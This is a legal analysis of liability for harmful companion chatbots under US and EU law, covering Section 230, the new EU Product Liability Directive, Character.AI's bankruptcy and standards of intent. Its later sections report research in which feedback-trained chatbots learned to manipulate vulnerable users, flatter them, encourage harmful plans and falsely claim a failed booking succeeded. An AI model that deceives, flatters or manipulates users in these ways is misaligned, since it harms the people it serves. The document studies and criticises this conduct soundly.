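Claims about addictive design can face a different obstacle, the legal protection of speech. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois ruling that Goldman cites, the court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, reasoning that speech does not lose protection because it is engaging. A companion chatbot company could make the same argument about a character users enjoy, but it would have more trouble applying it to late-night notifications or a missing age check.

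Goldman also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring them. After he wrote, the Supreme Court weakened this argument in June 2025 by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. A claim that an app lacked age checks to prevent sexual role-play with children is now stronger than a claim that it lacked them for ordinary conversation.

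### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network from most claims over its users' posts, but not a company that helped create or develop the information.

The company's own model, not another user, generates a companion chatbot's replies, so the company is at least arguably responsible for creating them. The company might respond that the model draws on text written by others and reacts to the user's prompts. This answer seems weak when the chatbot composes a new message for one person, such as a plea not to log off.

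Character.AI had a better argument for characters that users designed. If a user wrote that a character should threaten self-harm whenever someone tried to leave, part of the harmful information came from that user. But Garcia alleged that even these characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

A claim can also avoid Section 230 if it concerns something other than publishing. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The court held that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from its role as a publisher. The same reasoning could apply to a claim that a chatbot lacked age checks.

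The judge in *Garcia* did not discuss Section 230, so the case does not support Stan's claim that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Until an appeal court rules on the question, a claimant should prepare for this defence and make clear which harmful features or messages came from the company.

### The social media verdicts

The closest cases to have reached a jury are about social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube as a child. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes her lawyers' argument that the companies had built recommendations, autoplay and likes to maximise engagement. The jury awarded about $6 million in total, and the companies planned to appeal.

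The verdict shows that jurors can blame psychological harm on a product's design rather than on particular posts. Some of the features in the social media cases have direct equivalents in companion apps. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists push notifications, reward mechanics and missing age verification among them. A character that ends every reply with another question may also work much like an endless feed.

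The verdict was based on negligence, although Kumar and colleagues treat it as a model for product liability. The judge in the California state cases had rejected strict product liability in 2023 because she did not regard social media platforms as products. Even if ChatGPT is a service, the families suing OpenAI in California can still claim negligence, a claim that has already succeeded before a jury.

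The comparison has limits. Social media companies mostly distribute what other people write, so the plaintiffs had to focus on design to avoid Section 230. Chatbot companies generate the messages themselves, so Section 230 protects them less, but they can argue that they are being punished for their own speech. A single verdict also does not bind other courts, and an appeal could overturn it.

The $375 million in verdicts that Stan cites is a poor guide to what a family might receive, because a family's compensation depends on what happened to one person. The figure came from New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta, in which the jury imposed penalties for a very large number of violations.

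### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Winning a case is of limited use if the company cannot pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won an auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

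A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. An injured person then has to submit a claim to the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and may receive nothing if they miss it. Most injury claimants are unsecured creditors, who share what remains after the company has paid secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If $10 million remained for $100 million of such claims, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $500,000. A family still owed settlement money could face the same reduction. Insurance may provide more, so a claimant's lawyer should ask early which policies cover the period of the injury.

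The buyer may not have to pay for past injuries. Bankruptcy courts can approve a sale free of earlier claims, although judges disagree about how far this protects the buyer from claims by people who were not properly notified of the sale. The buyer is still responsible for its own conduct after taking over, including keeping a feature it knows is dangerous.

Claimants can also pursue other defendants, because the automatic pause generally covers only the bankrupt company. This makes the *Garcia* ruling on Google more valuable than it seemed in 2025. A family that can show Google took a substantial part in building a defective app can pursue a defendant with ample money. Families that have already settled with Google will normally have given up that option.

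The sale also puts evidence at risk. Character.AI says that user data will move to the buyer but that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). Keeping children's chats from a buyer protects their privacy, but a family may need those chats to prove its case. Parents considering a claim may want to demand now that the company preserve their child's complete chat history, and ask the bankruptcy court for an order if it refuses.

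## Bringing a product liability claim in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and settles several points that American families still have to argue about, including whether software is a product. It also helps injured people obtain evidence from the company and sometimes lets a court presume facts that those people cannot prove.

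The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026, and some summaries still give the original 9 December. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

This is a problem for users of Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT, which all reached the market years ago. An update can bring an old app under the new rules if it counts as a "substantial modification". Product safety law may define that threshold. If it doesn't, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. Adding romantic role-play to a homework assistant in 2027 would probably qualify, but replacing a language model with a slightly better one might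 not. A family whose child died in 2025 cannot use the new directive, even if a later update qualifies.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states must transpose the directive, meaning write it into national law, by 9 December 2026. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, reviewed their progress in September:

| Status in September 2026 | Member states |
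|---|---|
| **Law adopted** | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| **Draft law prepared** | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| **First steps, no published draft** | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| **No known progress** | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since enacted its new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A claimant in another country should check the current law there.

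A person generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that their country has failed to transpose. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who still suffers a loss may have a claim against the state.

### Software and the words it produces

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would probably fail under the new directive. Article 4 lists software as a product, and the recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) include AI systems that run in the cloud. A free app counts if the company supplies it in the course of business. The exemption for open-source software covers only non-commercial supply, so a company that builds a companion app on an open-source model is also responsible for the model's defects.

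The company could also argue that a chatbot's reply is information. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

But the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, while a companion chatbot's software composes the reply itself. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company's argument is strongest when a single false statement caused the harm, such as advice to take the wrong dose of a medicine, and much weaker when someone became ill after months of the chatbot flattering them and pleading with them not to leave.

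### Whom to sue when the company is outside the EU

Many companion apps come from American companies. The manufacturer is liable wherever it is based, but a judgment may be hard to enforce if the manufacturer has no assets in Europe. Article 8 therefore also allows claims against the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative and, if there is neither in the EU, a company that handles storage and delivery.

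These categories suit physical goods better than apps. Companion chatbots are not stored or shipped, and an app that users download directly may have no separate importer. An authorised representative is someone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. Some foreign companies have appointed a representative for data protection, and a claimant could argue that this representative qualifies. That argument is untested, and the examples in the recitals come from product safety law.

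A family that cannot find a liable company in the EU can ask a distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable unless it names such a company or its own supplier within a month. App stores will say that they are only intermediaries, and the rule covers an online platform only if its presentation of the product would lead an average consumer to think that the platform, or a trader under its control, provides the product. The request is still worth sending because the answer may reveal a European subsidiary.

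The supplier of the language model may be a better target. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the app maker, and the family can usually claim the full amount from either. The supplier can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. It would have a good defence if the app maker set up a neutral model to play a jealous girlfriend, but not if the model's output encouraged self-harm in every app that used it.

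### Which harm counts

The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under recital 21, the damage should be medically certified, affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Courts should consider the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases.

| What happened | Can it support a claim under the directive? |
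|---|---|
| A user died by suicide | Yes |
| A doctor diagnosed depression or an anxiety disorder | Yes |
| A character's threats upset the user for weeks, without a diagnosable condition | No |
| The user cannot stop using the app but has no diagnosis | No |
| The user lost friends or a partner | Not on its own; possibly as a consequence of a diagnosed illness |
| The user paid for a subscription out of guilt | Not on its own |
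| The app leaked the user's secrets | Not on its own |
| A faulty update erased years of conversations | Possibly, as destroyed data |

In each case where the answer is yes, the claimant must still prove the defect and the causal link, unless a presumption applies.

Dependence will cause the most disputes. The classification includes gaming disorder but has no specific diagnosis for chatbot dependence. A doctor might use the residual category for other addictive behaviours, but a company would contest this. A claimant who also has depression or an anxiety disorder should base the claim on that diagnosis.

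Once there is a recognised injury, compensation covers all the resulting material losses, such as lost income and the cost of therapy or a funeral. National law determines compensation for pain and suffering and other non-material losses, so the same illness may lead to much higher compensation in one country than in another. National law also determines whether parents can claim for their own suffering after a child's death.

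Other laws cover some of what the directive leaves out. Consumer law may let users recover subscription fees. Data protection law allows compensation for distress caused by a breach of its rules, however minor the distress. A user whose only harm is increased loneliness may have no claim if the app complied with both sets of rules.

If an update wipes a companion's memory, the user might claim for it under the rule on lost data and, where national law permits, also claim for the grief of losing it. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, so the company would probably reply that the memory is part of its product. But that exclusion appears in the provision on property, not the one on data.

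### What makes a companion chatbot defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what one user hoped for. Five of the circumstances listed in Article 7 matter most for companion chatbots.

**Presentation.** If a company advertises an app as a therapist, people may expect it to handle a crisis competently. A warning does not make a defective product safe, and under recital 31 a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. So a permanent "this is an AI" notice would not excuse a company whose app encourages self-harm.

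**Reasonably foreseeable use** includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and recital 31 mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. A company that lets users enter their own date of birth should expect some 13-year-olds to claim to be 18.

**The needs of the intended users.** An app sold to grieving people must be safe for them. This factor concerns the company's intended users, so it does not directly help a child who uses an app meant for adults. The child's family would instead argue that the child's use was foreseeable.

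A companion that keeps learning and adapting to each user may be harmless in its first week but harmful after six months. The court should consider how it changes, so a company that tests only short conversations with new accounts leaves part of its product untested.

Breaking a relevant safety rule, including one in the AI Act, counts towards a finding that a product is defective. A recall or an order from an authority also counts, but it does not automatically create a presumption of defect.

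A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Flourish's neutral farewells are therefore less decisive in Europe than they might be in an American state that requires proof of a safer alternative design. They can still help show what level of safety people may reasonably expect.

### Getting the company's evidence

Many European countries give claimants little access to the other side's documents. Under Article 9, a claimant can ask the court to order disclosure after starting proceedings and presenting enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The family of a girl who became severely depressed might submit her diagnosis, parts of her chat history, and tests showing that the app often discourages users from leaving.

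The request must be necessary and proportionate, so asking for "all documents about safety" is likely to fail. The family could instead ask for the girl's full logs, any safety alerts they triggered, the instructions given to the character at the time, and the company's tests with minors. The court can order the company to compile scattered evidence and present it in an understandable form. It can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents.

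Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. An in-house lawyer's memo describing the risk of dependence might therefore end up in court.

The company can also request evidence from the family, such as the girl's medical records or messages from other apps, if it shows that it needs this evidence for its defence. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if the family sues only the app maker, access to the model supplier's training records depends on national law.

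### When a court presumes a defect or a causal link

Article 10 contains five presumptions that can relieve the claimant of proving the defect, the causal link or both. The company can rebut all of them.

| Presumption | What the claimant must first show | How the company could respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect, after non-disclosure** | A plausible claim, and the company's failure to disclose relevant evidence as required | Show that it did comply, or prove by other means that the app was safe |
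| **Defect, after a safety breach** | The app broke a mandatory safety rule intended to protect against the risk of this damage | Show that it followed the rule, that the rule concerns a different risk, or that the app was safe anyway |
| **Defect, after an obvious malfunction** | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Show that the app worked normally or that the malfunction did not cause the damage |
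| **Causal link, from typical damage** | The app is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | Show that something else caused this person's illness |
| **Defect, causal link or both, because of excessive difficulty** | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

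The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes as an example of an obvious malfunction. A chatbot that gives a child instructions for suicide might qualify, but one that says "please don't go" would not, because it appears to be working as usual.

The presumption based on typical damage relies mainly on similar cases. Courts have yet to rule on the merits of the main companion chatbot claims, so the presumption will be of little use at first. It could become important if several judgments link the same design to the same illness.

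The presumption for excessive difficulty is probably the most useful to early claimants. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a possible source of difficulty, along with causal links that would require a claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. If the court agrees, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. This can make a large difference in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact.

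The claimant still needs evidence. If a man was already severely depressed and had used an app for two days before he attempted suicide, the difficulty of understanding language models does not make it likely that the app caused the attempt.

Countries may also apply this presumption differently. According to Lanphear and colleagues, Finland and Sweden omitted the word "excessive" from their proposals, which could make the presumption easier to use there. The directive does not expressly allow this variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

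### Defences and the effect of updates

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence will rarely help companion chatbot companies. It is not available if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, and a company has control as long as it can supply updates. For example, if a new model makes a previously harmless companion possessive, the company is responsible for the change.

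The defence also fails if the product is defective because it lacks an update needed to keep it safe. Recital 51 is mostly about cybersecurity, so a company might argue that this exception covers only security flaws, but Article 11(2)(c) refers to safety in general. A company that learns that its chatbot reinforces delusions and leaves it unchanged would have difficulty relying on the defence, even though the directive imposes no separate duty to issue updates.

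A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, even if the company's own staff had not read it. After De Freitas and colleagues published their audit in 2025, few companies could claim that manipulative farewells were undiscoverable. A company would have a better case if an illness emerged only after years of use and no earlier study had suggested the risk.

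Article 11 of the Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered when the product reached the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it. A company may argue that it only has to prove this for the time of launch. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which makes more sense for an app that the company can change every week. Finland does not allow this defence at all, while Germany keeps it for software.

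Compliance with the law is a defence only if the company proves that a legal requirement caused the defect, so following the AI Act is not enough by itself. This could happen if a compulsory reminder that the companion is not human drove an isolated user into a crisis, but such cases should be rare.

**Other people's conduct.** A court may reduce or refuse compensation because the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the damage. If a character on a defective app urged a girl to harm herself, the company would owe her full compensation even if another user had designed the character. The company cannot exclude or limit this liability in its terms of use.

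Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Only substantial modifications restart this period, not ordinary updates. Someone injured in 2036 by an app launched in early 2027 might therefore have only months to sue.

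### Claims based on fault and the withdrawn directive

National fault law still matters for older products, for harm that the directive excludes, and for businesses that use a chatbot without being its manufacturer. Claims under it differ from country to country, and the claimant usually has to prove carelessness and causation without the directive's new presumptions.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to bring. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. For other systems, which would include most companion chatbots, this presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law,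 according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it a big mistake, and the Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer would have to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The new product liability rules are a better answer to the critics, because they already treat AI software much like a phone charger.

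**Breaches of Article 5.** A breach of the bans on manipulation and exploitation in Article 5 of the AI Act could still support a claim under other laws, including the product liability directive. Under the directive, a claimant could argue that Article 5 is a mandatory safety requirement, so breaching it creates a presumption that the product is defective. The company would respond that Article 5 bans practices and does not set safety standards for products. The claimant could reasonably reply that the two bans exist largely to prevent physical and psychological harm.

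Claimants may also be able to sue under national fault law. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, for example, makes a person liable for breaching a law intended to protect others. Article 5 seems to fit because it protects people from manipulation, but German courts would have to decide whether it was meant to support individual claims. A claimant would also have to prove the breach, and no regulator has yet issued a decision against a companion chatbot that would help prove it.

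### Collective actions

A single user may not think it worth suing over a few months' subscription fees. Under Directive (EU) 2020/1828, consumer organisations and other bodies approved by a member state can bring representative actions over breaches of certain EU laws, including those on product liability, unfair commercial practices, data protection and AI.

The organisation can seek an injunction to stop a practice without proving that any individual suffered a loss or that the company acted intentionally or negligently. An injunction would suit a case about manipulative farewells, which affect many users in the same way. The organisation can also seek compensation or refunds, but only where EU or national law gives consumers a right to them. Each country decides whether its own residents must opt in or are included unless they opt out, while people living abroad must opt in.

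Claims for refunds are easier to handle together than claims for psychological injury. Every subscriber who received the same misleading message might be owed a similar amount, but two users with depression will have different histories and conversations. A court could decide once whether the app was defective and then examine causation and compensation person by person.

### The dispute over the burden of proof

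BEUC's study calls for a harmonised AI liability regime with a lighter burden of proof, compensation for psychological damage and stronger collective actions. The main argument for easing the burden is that the company holds most of the evidence.

German businesses opposed going further than the directive required. DIHK, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, told the Bundestag that the government's bill went beyond it in easing the burden of proof and would create disproportionate bureaucracy. DIHK's *Product liability extended* also predicts more litigation. BVMed (2026), which represents medical technology companies, fears a significant rise in mass claims, helped by investors who fund lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds.

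The new directive already gives BEUC part of what it wants, but only for products the directive covers. The business groups are right that a presumption can make a company pay for an illness it did not cause, especially when the illness has many possible causes. But companion chatbot companies are unusually well placed to rebut such a presumption because, unlike a kettle manufacturer, they may have a record of how the customer used the product, including every message sent and received.

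## Deciding whether intent or foreseeable harm must be shown

The EU's new product liability rules apply regardless of the company's state of mind. Some other laws require proof of what it intended, knew or should have known. Lawyers often rank these mental states. Suppose a companion app sends pleading messages to people who say goodnight, and some users with depression lose so much sleep that they become seriously ill.

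- **Purpose:** the company wanted this to happen.
- **Knowledge:** the company did not want it, but was practically certain that it would happen.
- **Recklessness:** the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead without a good reason.
- **Negligence:** the company failed to notice or reduce a risk that a reasonable company would have dealt with.
- **None:** the company's state of mind is irrelevant.

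| Law or claim | Lowest rung that is enough |
|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | Purpose for some of the listed techniques; none for notices |
| California SB 243 | Knowledge of the user's age for the extra duties to minors; otherwise none |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Knowledge of a misfortune under Article 9(c); something close to negligence for vulnerable groups the company did not target; otherwise mostly none |
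| US claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress | Recklessness |
| Punitive damages in California | Conscious disregard of other people's safety, which is close to recklessness |
| US negligence | Negligence |
| US strict product liability | None in name, but many design and warning claims depend on risks the company could have known about |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | None, since an objective or an effect is enough, although foreseeability still matters in practice |
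| FTC Act, Section 5 | None |
| New York's companion law; Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None |

A company's mental state can differ from one fact to another. It might intend to keep people talking, know that many of them are under 18, and be merely negligent about the harm. Anyone reading a statute should therefore check which fact the required mental state applies to.

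Recklessness is harder to prove than it sounds. Knox and colleagues note that, for purely emotional harm, a US claimant must show that the company "knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm" and behaved in a way that a civilised community would find intolerable.

### Whether manipulation has to be intentional

One argument for requiring intent rests on the definition of manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Elsewhere they add that the influence is intentional. On this view, if a model trained on many break-up messages once produces a sulky reply to "goodnight", nobody has targeted the user, and a fine would punish an accident. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) likewise argue in *Strengthening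 the EU AI Act* that intent separates purposeful from incidental manipulation.

Other philosophers think a manipulator needs to intend much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want while being reckless about how. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this.

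In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk also argues that manipulation need not be hidden, because a parent's guilt trip can be obvious and still be manipulative.

A company that tests twenty goodbye messages and keeps whichever one makes users stay longest fits this definition well. It may be careful with its statistics, but it does not consider whether users have any reason to stay. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because people took "careless" to mean that manipulators are lazy.

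The definition is too broad to serve as a law by itself. Klenk accepts that it covers many sales, and parents coaxing small children, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. A ban on all indifferent influence would outlaw much of advertising. The ban would be more workable if it also required serious harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also discusses an algorithm that tries out designs and keeps those that increase engagement. One could say that the algorithm has no intentions and so does not manipulate, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also call it manipulative when its designer took too little care to avoid manipulation. This last view suits the law best, since courts regularly judge whether a designer was careful.

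*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to discuss intent without assuming that software has a mind. A system has an *incentive* to manipulate if influencing people increases its reward during training. It has *intent* if its behaviour can be understood as planning towards a result rather than chance. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts when a tactic stops working. A tester could play a user who ignores appeals to guilt but responds to teasers, and see whether the chatbot switches to teasers. The paper stresses that designers remain responsible either way, and the European Commission cites it in its guidelines' passage on unplanned manipulation.

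Legal scholars have proposed several ways to deal with the lack of human intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims or the product's purpose, or relying on foreseeable effects instead. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person.

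Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would hold the company to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human would be liable only if they acted with purpose or knowledge. They argue that the law requires proof of a person's mental state mainly to protect human liberty, for example so that honest speakers are not afraid to speak, which is not a concern for a program because it has no such fear.

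Fear of being sued might lead the people who run the company to remove a harmless romantic character that adults enjoy. The proposal would also treat a company more harshly for using a chatbot than for employing a person. If a human on a paid chat line thoughtlessly upset a caller, a law that required knowledge would not apply, but under this proposal the same words from a chatbot could be enough for liability. Legislators may want that result, but a court cannot ignore the word "knows" in a statute.

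Separating the aim of influencing users from the aim of harming them resolves much of this dispute. The law can reasonably require proof that a company aimed to influence its users, and the company's retention targets will often provide it. But requiring proof of an aim to harm would exempt nearly every company, because hardly any want their customers to become ill.

### Models that learned to manipulate from user feedback

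Experiments support the claim that manipulation can arise without anyone planning it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

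In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, it learned to do so. In another setting, a chatbot learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because users disliked hearing about errors.

The researchers then made only a few of the therapy users vulnerable. A language model wrote a background for each user, in which vulnerable users came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Only the vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The backgrounds did not have to mention gullibility for this to happen.

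The safeguards had mixed results:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data | Did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but improved scores on standard safety tests |
| Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data | Often helped; in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling |
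| Testing the finished model for sycophancy and toxic language | With 2% vulnerable users, found no difference from the original model |

A company needs to test its chatbot with people who resemble its vulnerable users, because good average test scores are not enough to show that the chatbot treats those users well.

The experiment involved no real people, and most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The researchers decided in advance that vulnerable users would reward harmful replies. The results show what training can do if some users behave this way, but not how many do. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but today's leading models are much more capable, and their developers may use better safeguards.

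The researchers also let the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive the user for that supposed benefit. A claimant who finds such reasoning should not present it as proof of intent, because it may not reflect what produced the reply.

More recent experiments support the same conclusion. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. A company that optimises its chatbot for engagement and relies only on instructions to prevent harm is therefore taking a known risk.

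*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on human preferences can make models more sycophantic. Selecting among a model's draft replies can also magnify a small tendency, even if nobody has told the app to behave that way. Suppose 10% of a model's draft replies to a goodbye are clingy, and a scoring program that predicts users' reactions always ranks clingy drafts highest. If the app writes one draft, the user gets a clingy reply 10% of the time. If it writes ten and sends the highest-scoring one, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

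*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found that people preferred validating replies only slightly on average, often where agreement was appropriate. The preference for flattery varied with the subject and with how the ratings were collected. A company can therefore argue that manipulation was not an obvious result of ordinary feedback training, but it could have checked its own data for this bias.

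### Whether choosing engagement as a target amounts to knowledge

At least one companion app company has publicly described such a choice. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how Chai Research trained a scoring program on users' behaviour and used it to reject draft replies that were less likely to keep people engaged. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

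Chai clearly aimed to keep people talking, but this does not prove that it knew its app would manipulate them, because people also talk longer to a funny chatbot. Chai did better than most of its rivals in the farewell audit, although the company may have changed its methods since 2023.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests what else an engagement target might reward. In real chat logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people who are falling in love with a chatbot probably talk to it more anyway. But a scoring program trained on conversation length would score such messages higher whether or not they made the conversations longer.

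In US tort law, someone who knows that a result is "certain, or substantially certain" counts as having intended it, according to a passage of the Restatement that Ayres and Balkin quote. Choosing engagement as a target will rarely meet this standard by itself. What the company learned before and after the choice matters more:

| What the company knew | Likely rung for the manipulation |
|---|---|
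| It chose the target before the main research appeared and saw no warning signs | Negligence at most |
| It read the research, understood that the risk applied to its own app, and did no tests | Recklessness |
| Its own tests showed that the app put extra pressure on lonely users, and it kept the target | Knowledge |

Even in the last case, the company may not have known that anyone would be injured. A claimant who must prove knowledge of harm would also need evidence such as internal data showing that users who received these messages slept less or became more depressed.

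### Harm to some users and harm to this user

Negligence does not require knowledge, but the harm must have been foreseeable. Companies have often won on this point. Knox and colleagues describe how makers of video games and social media persuaded courts that a suicide or crime was not sufficiently foreseeable, or that the user's existing tendencies were to blame.

A large chatbot company will find this harder to argue if it has measured how many of its users are in distress. OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, the same month in which it reported 800 million weekly users:

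| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups may overlap, so the numbers should not be added together. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

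Estimating how many people might receive a bad reply also requires a failure rate. OpenAI reported that its new model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the model failed the 1.2 million people who might be planning suicide at the remaining rate of 9%, 108,000 of them would get a substandard reply each week. That figure is almost certainly too high, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test. Even if the real failure rate were a hundred times lower, about 1,080 of these people would still get a substandard reply each week. A company that has these figures would struggle to argue that such replies were unforeseeable.

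In a negligence claim, the claimant normally has to show that this kind of harm to someone in his position was foreseeable, not that the company could have identified him in advance. OpenAI therefore would not defeat the claim by arguing that any particular user had only about a 1 in 667 chance of being in the suicidal group.

The individual victim matters more when a claimant has to prove knowledge. The newer *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests limiting the "substantially certain" rule to cases where the harm is to a particular victim or someone in a small group. Otherwise every car manufacturer would be an intentional wrongdoer, since it knows some people will die in its cars. Multiplying a rate by 800 million users therefore supports negligence, and perhaps recklessness, but not intent.

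Unlike a car manufacturer, a chatbot company can often find out which customers are in danger. Suppose 1,500 of a company's million users are at risk of suicide, and its monitoring system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system would flag 1,350 users who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. About 1 in 8 flagged users would be at risk, compared with 1 in 667 of all users.

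A flag is easily enough to justify showing a helpline number and switching off messages that discourage the user from leaving. It would not justify calling the police on everyone flagged, because about seven in eight flags would be wrong. The company has reason to do more if the same person is flagged repeatedly or describes a plan in detail.

### What puts a company on notice

A company is legally "on notice" of a danger once it has information that should make a reasonable company act. Courts consider the information available at the time, so OpenAI's October 2025 figures do not by themselves show what it could foresee in 2024, though its internal records from that year might.

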